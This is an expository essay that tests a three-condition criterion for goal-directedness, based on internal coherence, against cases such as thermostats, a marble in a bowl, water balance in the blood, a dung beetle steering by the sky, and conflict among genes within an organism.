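# Internal coherence as a test of whether a system pursues a goal

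## What the criterion says and how it is tested

An ant infected with the lancet liver fluke, a parasitic flatworm, behaves normally most of the time, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. The fluke has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle, and the ant gains nothing from the climb. It is therefore hard to say whether the ant has one goal or two, or whether part of its behaviour serves a goal that is not its own.

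Biologists, philosophers and engineers attribute goals to a great many things besides people. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, lists some of what theorists have called goal-directed: an embryo growing into an adult, the control of body temperature, foraging, the writing of an article, the running of an engine. In each case there is an endpoint, a state or outcome toward which the system supposedly heads. But endpoints are easy to come by, since every process ends somewhere, and a theory of goals needs some way to tell a system that pursues an endpoint from one that merely arrives there. One proposal looks to the parts. A system pursues a goal, on this view, only if its parts jointly tend toward one endpoint across a stated range of environments. In full, the criterion has three conditions:

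1. Over a fixed range of environments, the system tends toward the endpoint.
2. It does so because its parts contribute jointly, and no part systematically works against the endpoint.
3. A description that gives the whole system one goal (a single-agent model) predicts its behaviour better, for its complexity, than a description that assigns different goals to different parts or to something inside the system (a divided model), and better than a description with no goals at all.

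The second condition concerns internal coherence, the degree to which a system's parts contribute to the same endpoint and do not work against it.

This three-part form combines work by three philosophers, none of whom put it quite this way. The first condition comes from Ernest Nagel (1977), who described systems that reach the same endpoint from different starting points and by different routes (plasticity) and return to their course after a disturbance (persistence). The second is Okasha's unity of purpose, the condition that an organism's traits all contribute to one overall goal. He was writing about evolved traits and Darwinian fitness, so applying the idea to the parts of a machine goes beyond what he claims. The third, a test of predictive success, comes from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). The three would probably not all accept the combined criterion, since Dennett set no separate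 condition on a system's parts and Okasha doubts that behaviour alone can settle what the goal of a process is.

Under the second condition, parts can oppose one another without opposing the endpoint. A car's brakes undo the work of its engine, but both help to bring the driver home. A part counts against the system if it regularly pushes away from the endpoint, but not if it only idles or occasionally breaks. Suppose a room has a heater set to 70 degrees and a separate cooler set to 60, each working harder the further the room is from its own setting. If the two are equally strong, the room settles at 65, whether it starts warmer or colder, and returns to 65 after someone opens and shuts a window. But neither device is directed at 65, since the heater still heats at 67 degrees and the cooler still cools at 63. A divided model with two goals also correctly predicts that the room will warm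 to 70 if someone unplugs the cooler, while a single-agent model with the goal of 65 does not.

### The range of environments

A thermostat set to 65 degrees and connected to a boiler will bring a closed room to about 65, whether the room starts cold or cool, and even if someone leaves a door open for a while. If someone moves the thermostat into the garden in January, the air around it stays cold, so it never shuts the boiler off and the house overheats. The thermostat therefore tends toward 65 degrees over a range of closed rooms, but not over one that includes gardens.

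Neither range is wrong, but a tester who picks one after seeing the results can get either verdict by including or excluding the garden. Any system could then pass. So the tester has to write down the range, the endpoint and the boundary of the system before the test begins. The boundary matters because the control mechanism by itself has nothing to do with heat. Dennett points out that the same mechanism, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Only the whole arrangement of sensor, switch, boiler and room tends toward 65 degrees.

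A range also has to allow for mistakes. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes takes in a bit of windblown bark. He proposes a "comparison set" of environments that resemble the actual one, given what the animal can perceive, and in which it really can do something to get food. Snapping at the bark still counts as food-seeking because it would probably have brought food in those environments.

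Passing the test over one range of circumstances implies little about another range. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the discussion under *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay by jbkjr. Shah asked why anyone should expect treating a system as an agent to predict it well in quite new kinds of circumstances, even if it has done so in every circumstance so far. jbkjr answered that one can demand a model that does carry over, but conceded that the grounds for expecting it to carry over must come from further assumptions about how the system works inside, and Shah agreed.

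### Dennett's intentional stance

The third condition rests on a method of prediction that Dennett calls the intentional stance, which he compares with two others. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but only physics will help if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and wants. In chess, this seldom identifies a single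 move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

Dennett saw that the method could count anything as an agent. The lectern in his lecture room could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replies that the prediction adds nothing new, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match. A correct prediction is therefore not enough; the single-agent model has to do better than a description without goals. In a passage that *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) reproduces, he counts some computers as intentional systems on this ground, because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them.

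The criterion includes the words "for its complexity" because a model with two goals can always match a model with one by making its two goals the same, so an extra goal is justified only if it improves the predictions. A single goal can also be so contorted that it amounts to a list of everything the system did. Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern exists in a body of data if some description of the data is shorter than the data. By that standard, a goal that takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself does not capture a pattern. For animals, the comparison between accuracy and simplicity remains informal, and a narrow win for either model should probably not count for much.

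Dennett argues that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. He is answering a version of an objection from Robert Nozick, that a good enough physicist could predict everything without goals, so goals exist only for observers of limited ability. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. He argues that they would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or not anybody notices it.

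Dennett accepts the thermostat as a degenerate case. Bennett does not, and his reason makes the third condition more precise. He holds that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects one particular chemical, stimulus and response account for the behavior, and saying that it seeks food adds nothing. Attributing the goal is justified when the animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different inputs, and the occasions have in common only that it could do something to get food. The thermostat does not meet this standard, because "It closes the switch below 65 degrees" is as short as any goal one could give it and predicts the same things. Indoors, the thermostat meets the first two conditions, but on the third a goal description is at best equal to the description of the switch.

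### Behaviour, mechanism and evolutionary history

Evidence for a goal may be behavioural (what the system does as conditions vary) or internal (what its parts are and how they work). Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with both. They examine a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a decision as more directed toward a quantity the better one can predict the decision by assuming that it maximises that quantity. A mouse that wanders a maze at random gets the lowest rating for cheese, and a mouse that always takes the one best route gets the highest. But if a black hole replaces the cheese, every route ends in the same place, and aimless wandering looks just like pursuit. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measure may escape this case, depending on how it is formalised. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing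 a range of conditions in which different behaviour would lead to different outcomes.

Their other difficulty, that behaviour does not show which goal a system has, is harder to avoid. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Okasha thinks that behaviour underdetermines the goal in biology too, and he would rather appeal directly to internal processes. But internal evidence also needs interpreting. Xu and Rivera, whom Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, trained classifiers on the internal activity of models that had learned from either sparse or dense training signals, and took sparseness to correspond to goal-directedness. Such a classifier relies on examples that its makers have already sorted, and it is no better than behavioural evidence for distinguishing one goal from a slightly more specific one.

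Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement can show only how well a formal model fits a system. Much of this is right and compatible with the criterion. People do choose the endpoint, the range and the list of rival models. Once they have chosen, which model predicts best does not depend on them, and that is the sense of "objective" Dennett was defending. The objection is still a problem for the choice of endpoint. If two endpoints yield the same predictions over the whole range, and the parts serve both equally well, the three conditions give no way to choose between them.

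There are also two ways to explain why a part does what it does. A proximate explanation gives the current mechanism, such as a nerve, a hormone or a switch. An evolutionary explanation (biologists often call it "ultimate") gives the advantage that led natural selection to favour the trait. Freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day show how much the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them constant, which experiments with artificial lamps can establish, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha confirms that light is the main cue but corrects Wright on the advantage, which is more likely something like escape from predators. In a lake, following the light also brings that advantage, but under a lamp the plankton follow the light even when it doesn't.

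The second condition therefore has two readings. The proximate reading requires that the parts contribute to the endpoint through the way they work now. The evolutionary reading requires that they are there because they contributed to it in the past. Okasha's unity of purpose is evolutionary. When he writes that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold, he is using a metaphor for the advantage of migrating, not describing a thought in the bird. A thermostat has no evolutionary history, so only the proximate reading applies to it. An animal may pass on one reading and fail on the other, so a verdict is hard to interpret unless it states which reading it uses.

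### Consistent choices

In economics and in writing on AI, "coherence" often means that an agent's choices fit one ranking of outcomes, so that if it takes A over B and B over C, it also takes A over C. Here, that property is called preference consistency. Utility theory builds on it. It concerns an agent's choices, whereas internal coherence concerns a system's parts, and either can occur without the other. The infected ant climbs the grass each evening and forages at other times. A single ranking that included the time of day would fit all of this behavior, even though the climb serves the fluke at the ant's expense. Conversely, a bird whose organs and habits all serve its survival might still choose inconsistently among three almost equally good kinds of seed. Shah has argued that preference consistency does not lead to the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply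 a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with him and argues that it at least pushes in that direction.

### Two kinds of failure

A system failing the test is different from the test misjudging the system. The heater at 70 and the cooler at 60 correctly fail when tested as a single system with the goal of 65. A tester who watches only the thermometer will wrongly pass them because the test is flawed.

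A tester can also miss a goal that a system does have. A weak animal may try to get food and rarely succeed, and a tester who only counts successes will conclude that it has no such goal. Everitt and colleagues, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard describe, guard against this by first estimating what an agent is able to do and then assessing how much of that ability it uses on the task. The tester may also have named the wrong endpoint. A mouse that is after any food at all will seem to fail as a cheese-seeker when it turns aside for a nut. The remedy is to name a broader endpoint and test it on new observations, since the old ones can't support a goal that was adjusted to fit them.

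## A marble in a bowl and water in the blood

If someone nudges a marble at the bottom of a bowl, it rolls back and forth and then comes to rest at the bottom again. Drinking a glass of water dilutes the blood slightly, but before long the blood is back to about 90 percent water. Both systems return to an endpoint after a disturbance in either direction. Most writers on the subject want to say that the blood system pursues a goal and the marble does not, but it has been hard to explain why.

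Ernest Nagel used the water in the blood as one of his main examples. According to the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the system's two main parts are the kidneys, which take water out of the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. When the share of water rises or falls, both rates change in a way that brings it back. Nagel wanted to describe this arrangement without mentioning purposes, to show that a biologist who attributes a goal to it is making an ordinary claim about causes.

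### Nagel's analysis

Nagel considers a system S and an endpoint G, which is some state of S. The parts of S that make a difference to G are called A, B and C, and each has a variable for its current state. Together, these variables describe the state of S. Suppose that S is in G and the state of A changes. Nagel calls the change a primary variation if it would take S out of G with B and C unchanged. S is "directively organized" toward G if, for every primary variation within a certain range, B and C change in ways that keep S in G or bring it back. A further variable for the environment allows for outside disturbances, such as a drink or a hot day. The range can be wide or narrow, so directive organization comes in degrees.

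In the blood, the state variables are the rates at which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and G is a narrow band around 90 percent water, say from 89.85 to 90.15. The numbers in this example are invented. The blood weighs 5,000 grams, of which 4,500 are water. At rest, the kidneys remove 10 grams of water a minute and the muscles release 10. For every 10 grams of surplus water, the kidneys remove an extra 0.6 grams a minute and the muscles release 0.4 grams less, so together they reduce the surplus by a tenth each minute. The disturbance is a drink that adds 100 grams of water at once.

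| Time (invented figures) | Surplus water (g) | Kidneys remove (g/min) | Muscles release (g/min) | Water in blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drink | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 90.00% |
| Just after | 100 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 90.20% |
| 10 minutes later | 35 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 90.07% |
| 30 minutes later | 4 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 90.01% |

If both organs had stayed at 10 grams a minute, the blood would have remained at 90.2 percent, outside the band. The drink is therefore the kind of disturbance Nagel had in mind, and the changes in the two organs compensate for it.

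A disturbance can also come from inside. Suppose disease weakens the kidneys so that they always remove 5 grams a minute less than before. Water builds up until the surplus reaches 50 grams. At that point the kidneys remove 8 grams a minute, the muscles release 8, and the blood settles at 90.10 percent, still within the band. If the muscles had not responded, the surplus would have grown to about 83 grams and the blood would have settled at 90.16 percent, just outside the band. Each organ responds only to the water in the blood, not to the other organ, but both are needed to keep the blood within the band. This is a simple case of parts contributing jointly to an endpoint.

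### Does orthogonality exclude the marble?

Nagel's two behavioural marks of a goal are plasticity and persistence. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) defines them so that a plastic system must actually achieve the outcome, and a persistent one must compensate for any disturbance within a certain range.

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) propose ways to measure persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move toward the goal, rather than away from it, after a disturbance. They correct for chance because something moving at random will also move toward the goal some of the time. They measure plasticity by how much longer a thing's path becomes as it starts farther from the goal, compared with the path of something that heads straight there. They measure the path rather than only whether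 the thing arrives, because even something moving at random on a line or a plane will eventually reach any given point. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and found that persistence and plasticity seem to be partly independent. They set no threshold above which a system counts as having a goal.

The marble has both properties. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it still gets there if someone flicks it on the way down. A pendulum pushed by a gust of wind also settles back at its lowest point. Nagel admitted that if these two properties were enough, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the label would be useless. He therefore added a requirement he called orthogonality: within certain limits, any value of one controlling variable must be compatible with any values of the others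 at the same moment.

This seems to work. For a small displacement x in a round bowl of radius r, the force pushing a marble of mass m back toward the centre is roughly mgx/r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The laws of motion allow only one value for the force at each position of the marble. By contrast, kidneys that remove 16 grams a minute could, as far as the laws of nature go, exist alongside muscles that release 6, 10 or 14. Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

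But Bedau shows that what the independence requirement excludes depends on which variables have to be independent. If any two will do, it excludes only idealised marbles and pendulums. A pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature, depends on two independent variables, and it has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. Requiring two independent restoring forces does not help, since a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet under it has two. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles do not respond to each other. And if the disturbing forces have to be independent of the restoring ones, no working system qualifies, since a working system matches its response to the disturbance.

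Nagel answered this last problem by requiring the match to come from the way the system is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. The steam engine meets this requirement, because the match disappears when the governor is removed. Bedau replies that the match also disappears when someone slices the sides off the bowl. This seems right, since an upturned bowl has the same parts and obeys the same laws, but the marble rolls away from the centre. Bedau also considers whether the causal link between disturbance and correction has to be indirect, and designs an absurd pendulum with a balloon, a rubber band, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a temperature that depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, but the result is still a pendulum. So orthogonality excludes the marble only on readings that admit other pendulums or exclude the blood. Okasha calls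 the requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau's examples suggest that clarifying it would not make it work.

Bedau himself proposes that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The marble moves exactly as before, but now its movements benefit the creature and form part of a goal-directed system. This gives the marble a function, which is not the same as a goal of its own. Bedau's proposal also makes whether something has a goal depend on a theory of what is good for what, which a tester who wants to predict behaviour doesn't need.

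The comparison of models excludes the marble more directly. The formula for the force predicts how fast the marble will return, how far it will overshoot, and what it will do if someone turns the bowl over. "It is heading for the bottom" predicts less, and is wrong about the upturned bowl. With the invented figures for the blood, two short rules about kidneys and muscles predict everything that the goal predicts, and more exactly. A goal becomes useful when there are many ways to correct the error. Nagel also mentions the skin, and real animals drink when they are thirsty. Someone who knows only that the system keeps its water near 90 percent can predict that if one organ weakens, something else will probably make up for it, without knowing what. If the blood passes, it does so narrowly, because it has several routes to the endpoint.

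### Correlation, feedback and basins of attraction

Gerd Sommerhoff, whose *Analytical Biology* (1950) gave Nagel much of his account, approached the problem through what he called directive correlation. An earlier variable affects both a system's circumstances and its response. The two are directively correlated if, over a range of values of that variable, they vary together so that each pair produces a certain later outcome, while mismatched pairs would not. For example, when a man is outdoors on a cold night, the air temperature affects both how fast he loses heat and how hard he shivers. Within a certain range of temperatures, his shivering makes up for the heat he loses, and his body stays near 37 degrees. If he shivered as hard on a mild night as on a freezing one, he would overheat.

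The useful part of this account is that a system with directive correlation could have responded in a way that didn't match its circumstances, and its organisation prevents this. The kidneys could remove a lot of water from the blood of someone who is short of it, but in a healthy body they don't. However, Sommerhoff, like Nagel, has to say that circumstances and response are independent apart from the system's organisation, so the marble in the bowl is a problem for him too.

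In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had already proposed a test based on mechanism. They tied purposeful behaviour to negative feedback, in which some of a machine's output returns as input and reduces its error. A homing torpedo detects the sound of a ship, turns toward it, and detects the sound again from its new heading. The marble has no sensor and no separate signal that someone could cut, so a strict feedback account excludes it. Yet in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener counted even a magnetic compass as purposeful.

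A machine can also use feedback and still fail to reach its target. The 1943 paper discusses machines whose corrections are so badly damped that they overshoot the target every time and never settle. A tester who watched only the outcome would not realize that the machine was correcting toward anything, but could find the signal, the comparison and the correction by looking inside.

*The Ground of Optimization* (2020), by AI safety researcher Alex Flint, goes back to judging systems by their behaviour. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if perturbed on the way. For the marble, the target is the bottom of the bowl and the basin is everything inside the rim. For the blood, the target is the band around 90 percent and the basin is every state from which the organs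 can still bring it back. Both are optimizing systems by this definition, and so is the room from the previous section that settles at 65 degrees between a heater and a cooler.

Flint's definition clearly states the criterion's first condition, since it requires the tester to say what the target is and how far from it the system can start. It does not require the parts to agree, and was not meant to. The parts of the blood system do agree, and a tester can check this without watching the endpoint. The kidneys and muscles each return to their resting rates when the blood is at 90 percent, whereas both machines in the room are still running when it is at 65 degrees.

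### Which goal?

The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole that nothing comes out of. Tugby explains that the crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but fits other goals equally well. Knowing what the cat would have done in other circumstances doesn't settle which goal it had. It would have pounced if a mouse had appeared, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, and that doesn't show that it was crouching there for cream.

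Such conditional claims can also be false of a cat that really is after a mouse. Suppose that just as a mouse appears, the owner holds out salmon, which the cat prefers. The cat would then not catch the mouse, although that was its goal until then. Tugby argues that adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help, because the condition is either impossible to spell out, since the list of possible obstacles has no end, or empty, since an obstacle is whatever stops the cat from getting the mouse. He suggests instead that being directed at a goal may be a real power of the system, which makes the conditionals true when they are true. Even if he is right, a tester would still need a way to find out which power the cat has.

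The tester can avoid the endless list by fixing a range of environments in advance (a mouse, a bird, cream, a mouse and salmon together) and comparing how well each goal predicts what the cat does across all of them. "Food, and the best available" will probably predict best. This leaves open what the cat had in mind when it crouched in front of the silent hole, because the test is about what a system tends toward over a range of environments, and a single crouch is not enough evidence for any test.

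The problem also arises at equilibrium because, as Bedau points out, a faulty system will be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. With the weakened kidneys, the blood returns to 90.10 percent water after every disturbance, so judging by behaviour alone, the sick body's goal would be 90.10 percent. The parts again provide evidence that the behaviour doesn't, because at 90.10 percent the muscles are still holding back water and the kidneys are still working above their lowered resting rate. The blood has settled there because the organs can't get it any lower, not because they would stop at that level.

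### The dried-up stream

A salmon returns from the sea to breed in the stream where it hatched. Ernst Mayr, who held that an evolved program is what makes a process goal-directed, gave arrival at that stream as the goal of the journey. Suppose the stream dried up while the fish was away. The fish swims up the river, searches near where the stream used to come in, and never arrives. The definition of plasticity above requires a system to achieve the outcome, and this fish can't achieve it by any path. A feedback account has trouble too, because the missing stream sends no signal. Nagel's analysis requires that the parts be able to adjust to reach the endpoint, and no adjustment would be enough here.

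The natural reply is that the fish would have reached the stream if there had been water in it. A fixed range makes this precise. If the range covers the rivers salmon ordinarily meet, including streams that still flow, the salmon passes, and the dry year counts as one failure among many successes. Lee and McShea's measure of persistence may also help, since it measures movement toward a goal rather than arrival. As long as something in the river still guides the fish toward the mouth of the dry stream, we can test whether it turns that way more often than chance would predict.

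This works for the salmon because there is water in other streams and in other years. It does not work for a knight who is looking for the Holy Grail, another of Scheffler's examples. Knights do not find the Grail in any ordinary range of environments, and including imaginary environments would be guesswork. The knight's goal seems clear anyway, because he can say what he is looking for and his search makes sense in light of it. Some philosophers have therefore proposed that a system's goal is whatever its inner representation depicts. Tugby objects that simple systems such as thermostats do not seem to literally have representations. The criterion is weaker for the knight than for the salmon. It can test whether he is pursuing intermediate endpoints, such as reaching the next castle where someone claims to have seen the Grail, but it cannot show by success over a range that he is after the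 Grail itself.

### Changing the range

A light tap sends the marble up the side of the bowl and it rolls back, but a hard one sends it over the rim and across the floor. The marble therefore tends toward the bottom if the range tested is "anywhere in the bowl", but not if it is "anywhere in the room". The body's control of water in the blood also fails when the disturbance is large enough. With the invented figures, the blood of someone who sips 5 grams of water a minute will settle at 90.1 percent water, inside the band, while at 10 grams a minute it will settle at 90.2, outside it. A tester could reverse the usual verdict by choosing a gentle range for the marble and a harsh one for the blood.

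Writing the range down first prevents cheating but doesn't settle which range to use. Nagel's own response, that systems are directively organized to a greater or lesser degree, partly solves this problem. The result is then the width of a range instead of a yes or no, so we can say that a healthy kidney copes with a wider range than a diseased one. Comparing a marble with a kidney is harder, because nobody knows how to convert centimetres of bowl into grams of water.

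Nagel also accepted that whether a system counts as goal-directed might depend on the perspective and the assumptions behind the analysis, as well as on the range. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (2012) quotes the passage, from 1961, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. Before Newton, people commonly thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were heading for their natural places. The criterion gives a reason for abandoning that view, because once physicists had a description without goals that predicted falling bodies better, the goal added nothing to the prediction. A verdict in favour of a goal is therefore provisional, since someone may later find a better description without one.

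### The dung beetle and the sky

Nagel, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow all explain goal-directedness by how the system itself works. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, explain it by something outside the system. On their field theory, a larger field surrounds a goal-directed thing and directs it. Their main example is a dung beetle that has to get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle uses the pattern of polarized light in the sky to keep a straight course over stones, through grass and even across an experimenter's hand. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

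Babcock and McShea argue that nothing inside the beetle could have guided it on its own. A built-in map would fail wherever it did not match the ground, and a built-in sequence of steps would fail as soon as a stone blocked the way. The light can correct any mistake because it is present wherever the beetle wanders. They make the same argument about a growing embryo, in which chemical gradients much larger than a cell guide the cells to their places. They also accept, as most philosophers would not, that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity directs it to the bottom. The marble would presumably count too. The rock lacks agency, which on their view requires the directing field to lie inside the thing itself. For example, a swimmer in a rip current moves away from the shore because of the water, whereas someone who swims out to escape noisy children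 does so because of states of their own brain.

The shields are good evidence against any account that explains the behavior entirely by what is inside the animal. A shielded beetle presumably has the same legs, brain and muscles as before, working together just as well, but it no longer gets away from the pile. So coherent parts are not enough to produce a tendency toward an endpoint. This is one reason the criterion needs a stated range of environments, which for the beetle must be limited to those where it can see the sky.

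The beetle's direction may not come from the sky alone. Babcock and McShea grant that the beetle's internal mechanisms are necessary, and that field theory does not predict which things will behave in a goal-directed way when they enter a field. A pebble on the same ground under the same light stays where it is. Polarized light provides a compass but does not indicate where a dung pile is, although Babcock and McShea write that only the light carries the information about which way to go. Researchers have found neurons whose activity correlates with what they call "celestial snapshots", which suggests that the beetle stores a view of the sky and steers by it. If so, two beetles could leave the same pile in different directions under the same sky because they had stored different views.

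The bowl and gravity account for nearly everything the marble does, and the marble contributes little beyond being round and heavy. Internal coherence explains nothing about the marble because it has no parts that could work against each other, as a beetle's eyes, brain and legs could. If the beetle's eyes tracked the sky perfectly but its legs kept turning it back toward the pile, it would lose its dung even though the light was the same. The field of light explains how a beetle can hold a straight course, but we need internal coherence to explain why its parts use the light to take the ball away from the pile.

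## An ordinary animal whose traits serve one end

A scrub jay hides food and comes back for it later. If other birds are watching, it waits before hiding anything, and it chooses places they can't see. Its eyes, memory, wings and beak all help it to have food later, which helps it to survive and breed. No part of the bird seems to work against this. Most animals are like the jay most of the time, so people rarely think to ask whether an animal's parts all serve the same end. Okasha argues that this unity matters because biologists rely on it whenever they explain an evolved behaviour by what the animal wants.

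Female rats kill their malformed pups, a biologist may say, because they know that the pups won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Like the swallows' wish to escape the cold, this is a metaphor for an evolutionary advantage. Okasha's argument about when the metaphor is appropriate has five steps:

1. Functions belong to traits, whereas goals belong to whole organisms.
2. We can give an organism a goal only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one end, its fitness.
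3. Traits evolve in this way only if the genes behind them have the same evolutionary interests, so that what helps one gene into the next generation helps the others.
4. Natural selection has given most organisms ways to suppress conflict among their genes and cells.
5. So biologists can usually treat an organism as an agent that pursues fitness.

Fitness here means, roughly, how many surviving offspring an animal leaves. Biologists often use inclusive fitness instead, which also counts the animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

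### Function and goal

It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Any trait can have a function, but only something that unfolds over time, such as a behaviour or a process, can have a goal. When a behaviour has both, they are usually the same. For example, attracting mates is both the function and the goal of a bird's courtship dance.

Wright's plankton are an exception, since they follow the light and probably gain safety from predators by doing so. Okasha accepts that a function can differ from a goal in this way, when the advantage merely accompanies the goal. Wright also thought the function could be a later consequence of the goal, but Okasha is more doubtful about this. Suppose hiding food leads to a full store, which leads to survival. If survival is an advantage, so is the full store that brings it about, and which of the two we call the function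 of hiding food is partly a matter of convention. In a chain like this, we can always choose the function so that it matches the goal.

We can usually restate the goal of a behaviour as a goal of the animal. For example, the function of an alarm call belongs to the call, but we would say that the meerkat making it is trying to warn the others. Okasha notes that this doesn't work for internal processes. Regulating water in the blood has an endpoint, but it would be odd to say that the animal is trying to keep its blood at 90 percent water. The first step of the argument therefore holds for the metaphor that evolutionary biologists use, but not for every use of the word "goal", and a tester can still apply the criterion to a part of an animal.

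Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for which things are candidates for having a goal. They ask what would happen if someone moved a thing to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms would survive and could still reproduce. A heart would die unless a surgeon connected it to the right vessels, and a human gene would not replicate. Bourrat and Barron still allow people to say that the heart is for pumping blood, because this is convenient shorthand for a long explanation involving fluids, muscles and nerves.

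One of Bourrat and Barron's examples challenges the idea that only whole organisms have goals. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places in the genome, encode the enzymes that do the copying. Such a stretch can multiply almost anywhere in a cell's DNA, so within the cell it is also a candidate for having a goal. An animal can therefore contain parts that are candidates for having their own goals, and nothing in their test ensures that these parts serve the animal.

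### Why an animal's genes usually agree

Okasha imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could easily spread, even though the mother would lose healthy offspring. Fewer copies of most of her other genes would be passed on, because they are as likely to be in the dead pups as in the survivors, and selection would favour any of them that stopped the killing. The mouse and the rat both kill their young, but only the rat's behaviour makes sense as a way to pursue her own reproduction. We can explain the mouse's behaviour by how the gene spreads, but not by what the mouse wants.

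Genes like this are rare because the genes in an animal usually reach the next generation together. When meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, is fair, each of the two copies of a gene has an even chance of getting into any given egg or sperm. A gene then does best if the animal has many surviving offspring. The exceptions include parasites, whose genes leave the body by a different route, and some chromosomes that get into more than half of the eggs or sperm. Okasha mentions two other arrangements that limit conflict. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and have their own genes, usually come from only one parent, so mitochondria from two parents don't compete in the same body. Programmed cell death removes cells that might otherwise multiply at the body's expense.

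Okasha's claim that selection usually succeeds in suppressing conflict is empirical. He supports it with these mechanisms and the evident cohesion of most organisms, but he doesn't count how many traits serve the organism and how many don't. He also grants that many species have some conflict among their genes. The claim probably holds for large conflicts, since an animal whose genes worked against each other in most respects would hardly develop. It is less certain for small conflicts, which may go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

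Shared interests don't guarantee that an animal's traits will benefit it. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, list other things that can prevent adaptation, including mutation, weak selection, small populations and changing environments. They describe insects that lay their eggs on panes of glass and the hoods of cars, apparently mistaking them for water. This helps none of the insect's genes, even though its eyes, nerves and legs work together to do it. The insect still has unity of purpose, because its parts evolved by helping its ancestors lay eggs in water, but it no longer reaches the endpoint because its surroundings have changed. Whether it passes the test therefore depends on whether it is tested across a range of ponds or a range of car parks.

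Parts can also cooperate without sharing evolutionary interests. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* (2026) discusses microbes that contribute to their host's physiology but often gain no fitness from doing so. A microbe that helps an animal digest its food is a contributing part on the proximate reading of coherence, but may not belong to the animal on the evolutionary reading. The third step of Okasha's argument therefore concerns only the evolutionary reading.

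The choice of endpoint also matters, because biologists often say that an animal's goal is "survival and reproduction" as if the two never conflicted. In *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, the males mate so frenziedly in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and they die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. DiFrisco and Gawne use the example to argue that we have to judge what is adaptive by counting an animal's offspring, not by what looks good for the animal. A tester who chose survival as the endpoint would find that the male's behaviour works against it, even though the same behaviour contributes to reproduction. When the two conflict, only fitness can serve as the single end that the traits share.

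### How much conflict is too much?

In his review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Robert Wilson objects that the requirement of unity is either too strict or too weak. If one trait that evolved for some other reason were enough to destroy unity, hardly any organism would be unified. Wilson recognises that Okasha doesn't mean anything so strict. But if an organism can have some disunity and still be an agent, it is hard to say how much disunity it takes before a biologist must stop treating it as one.

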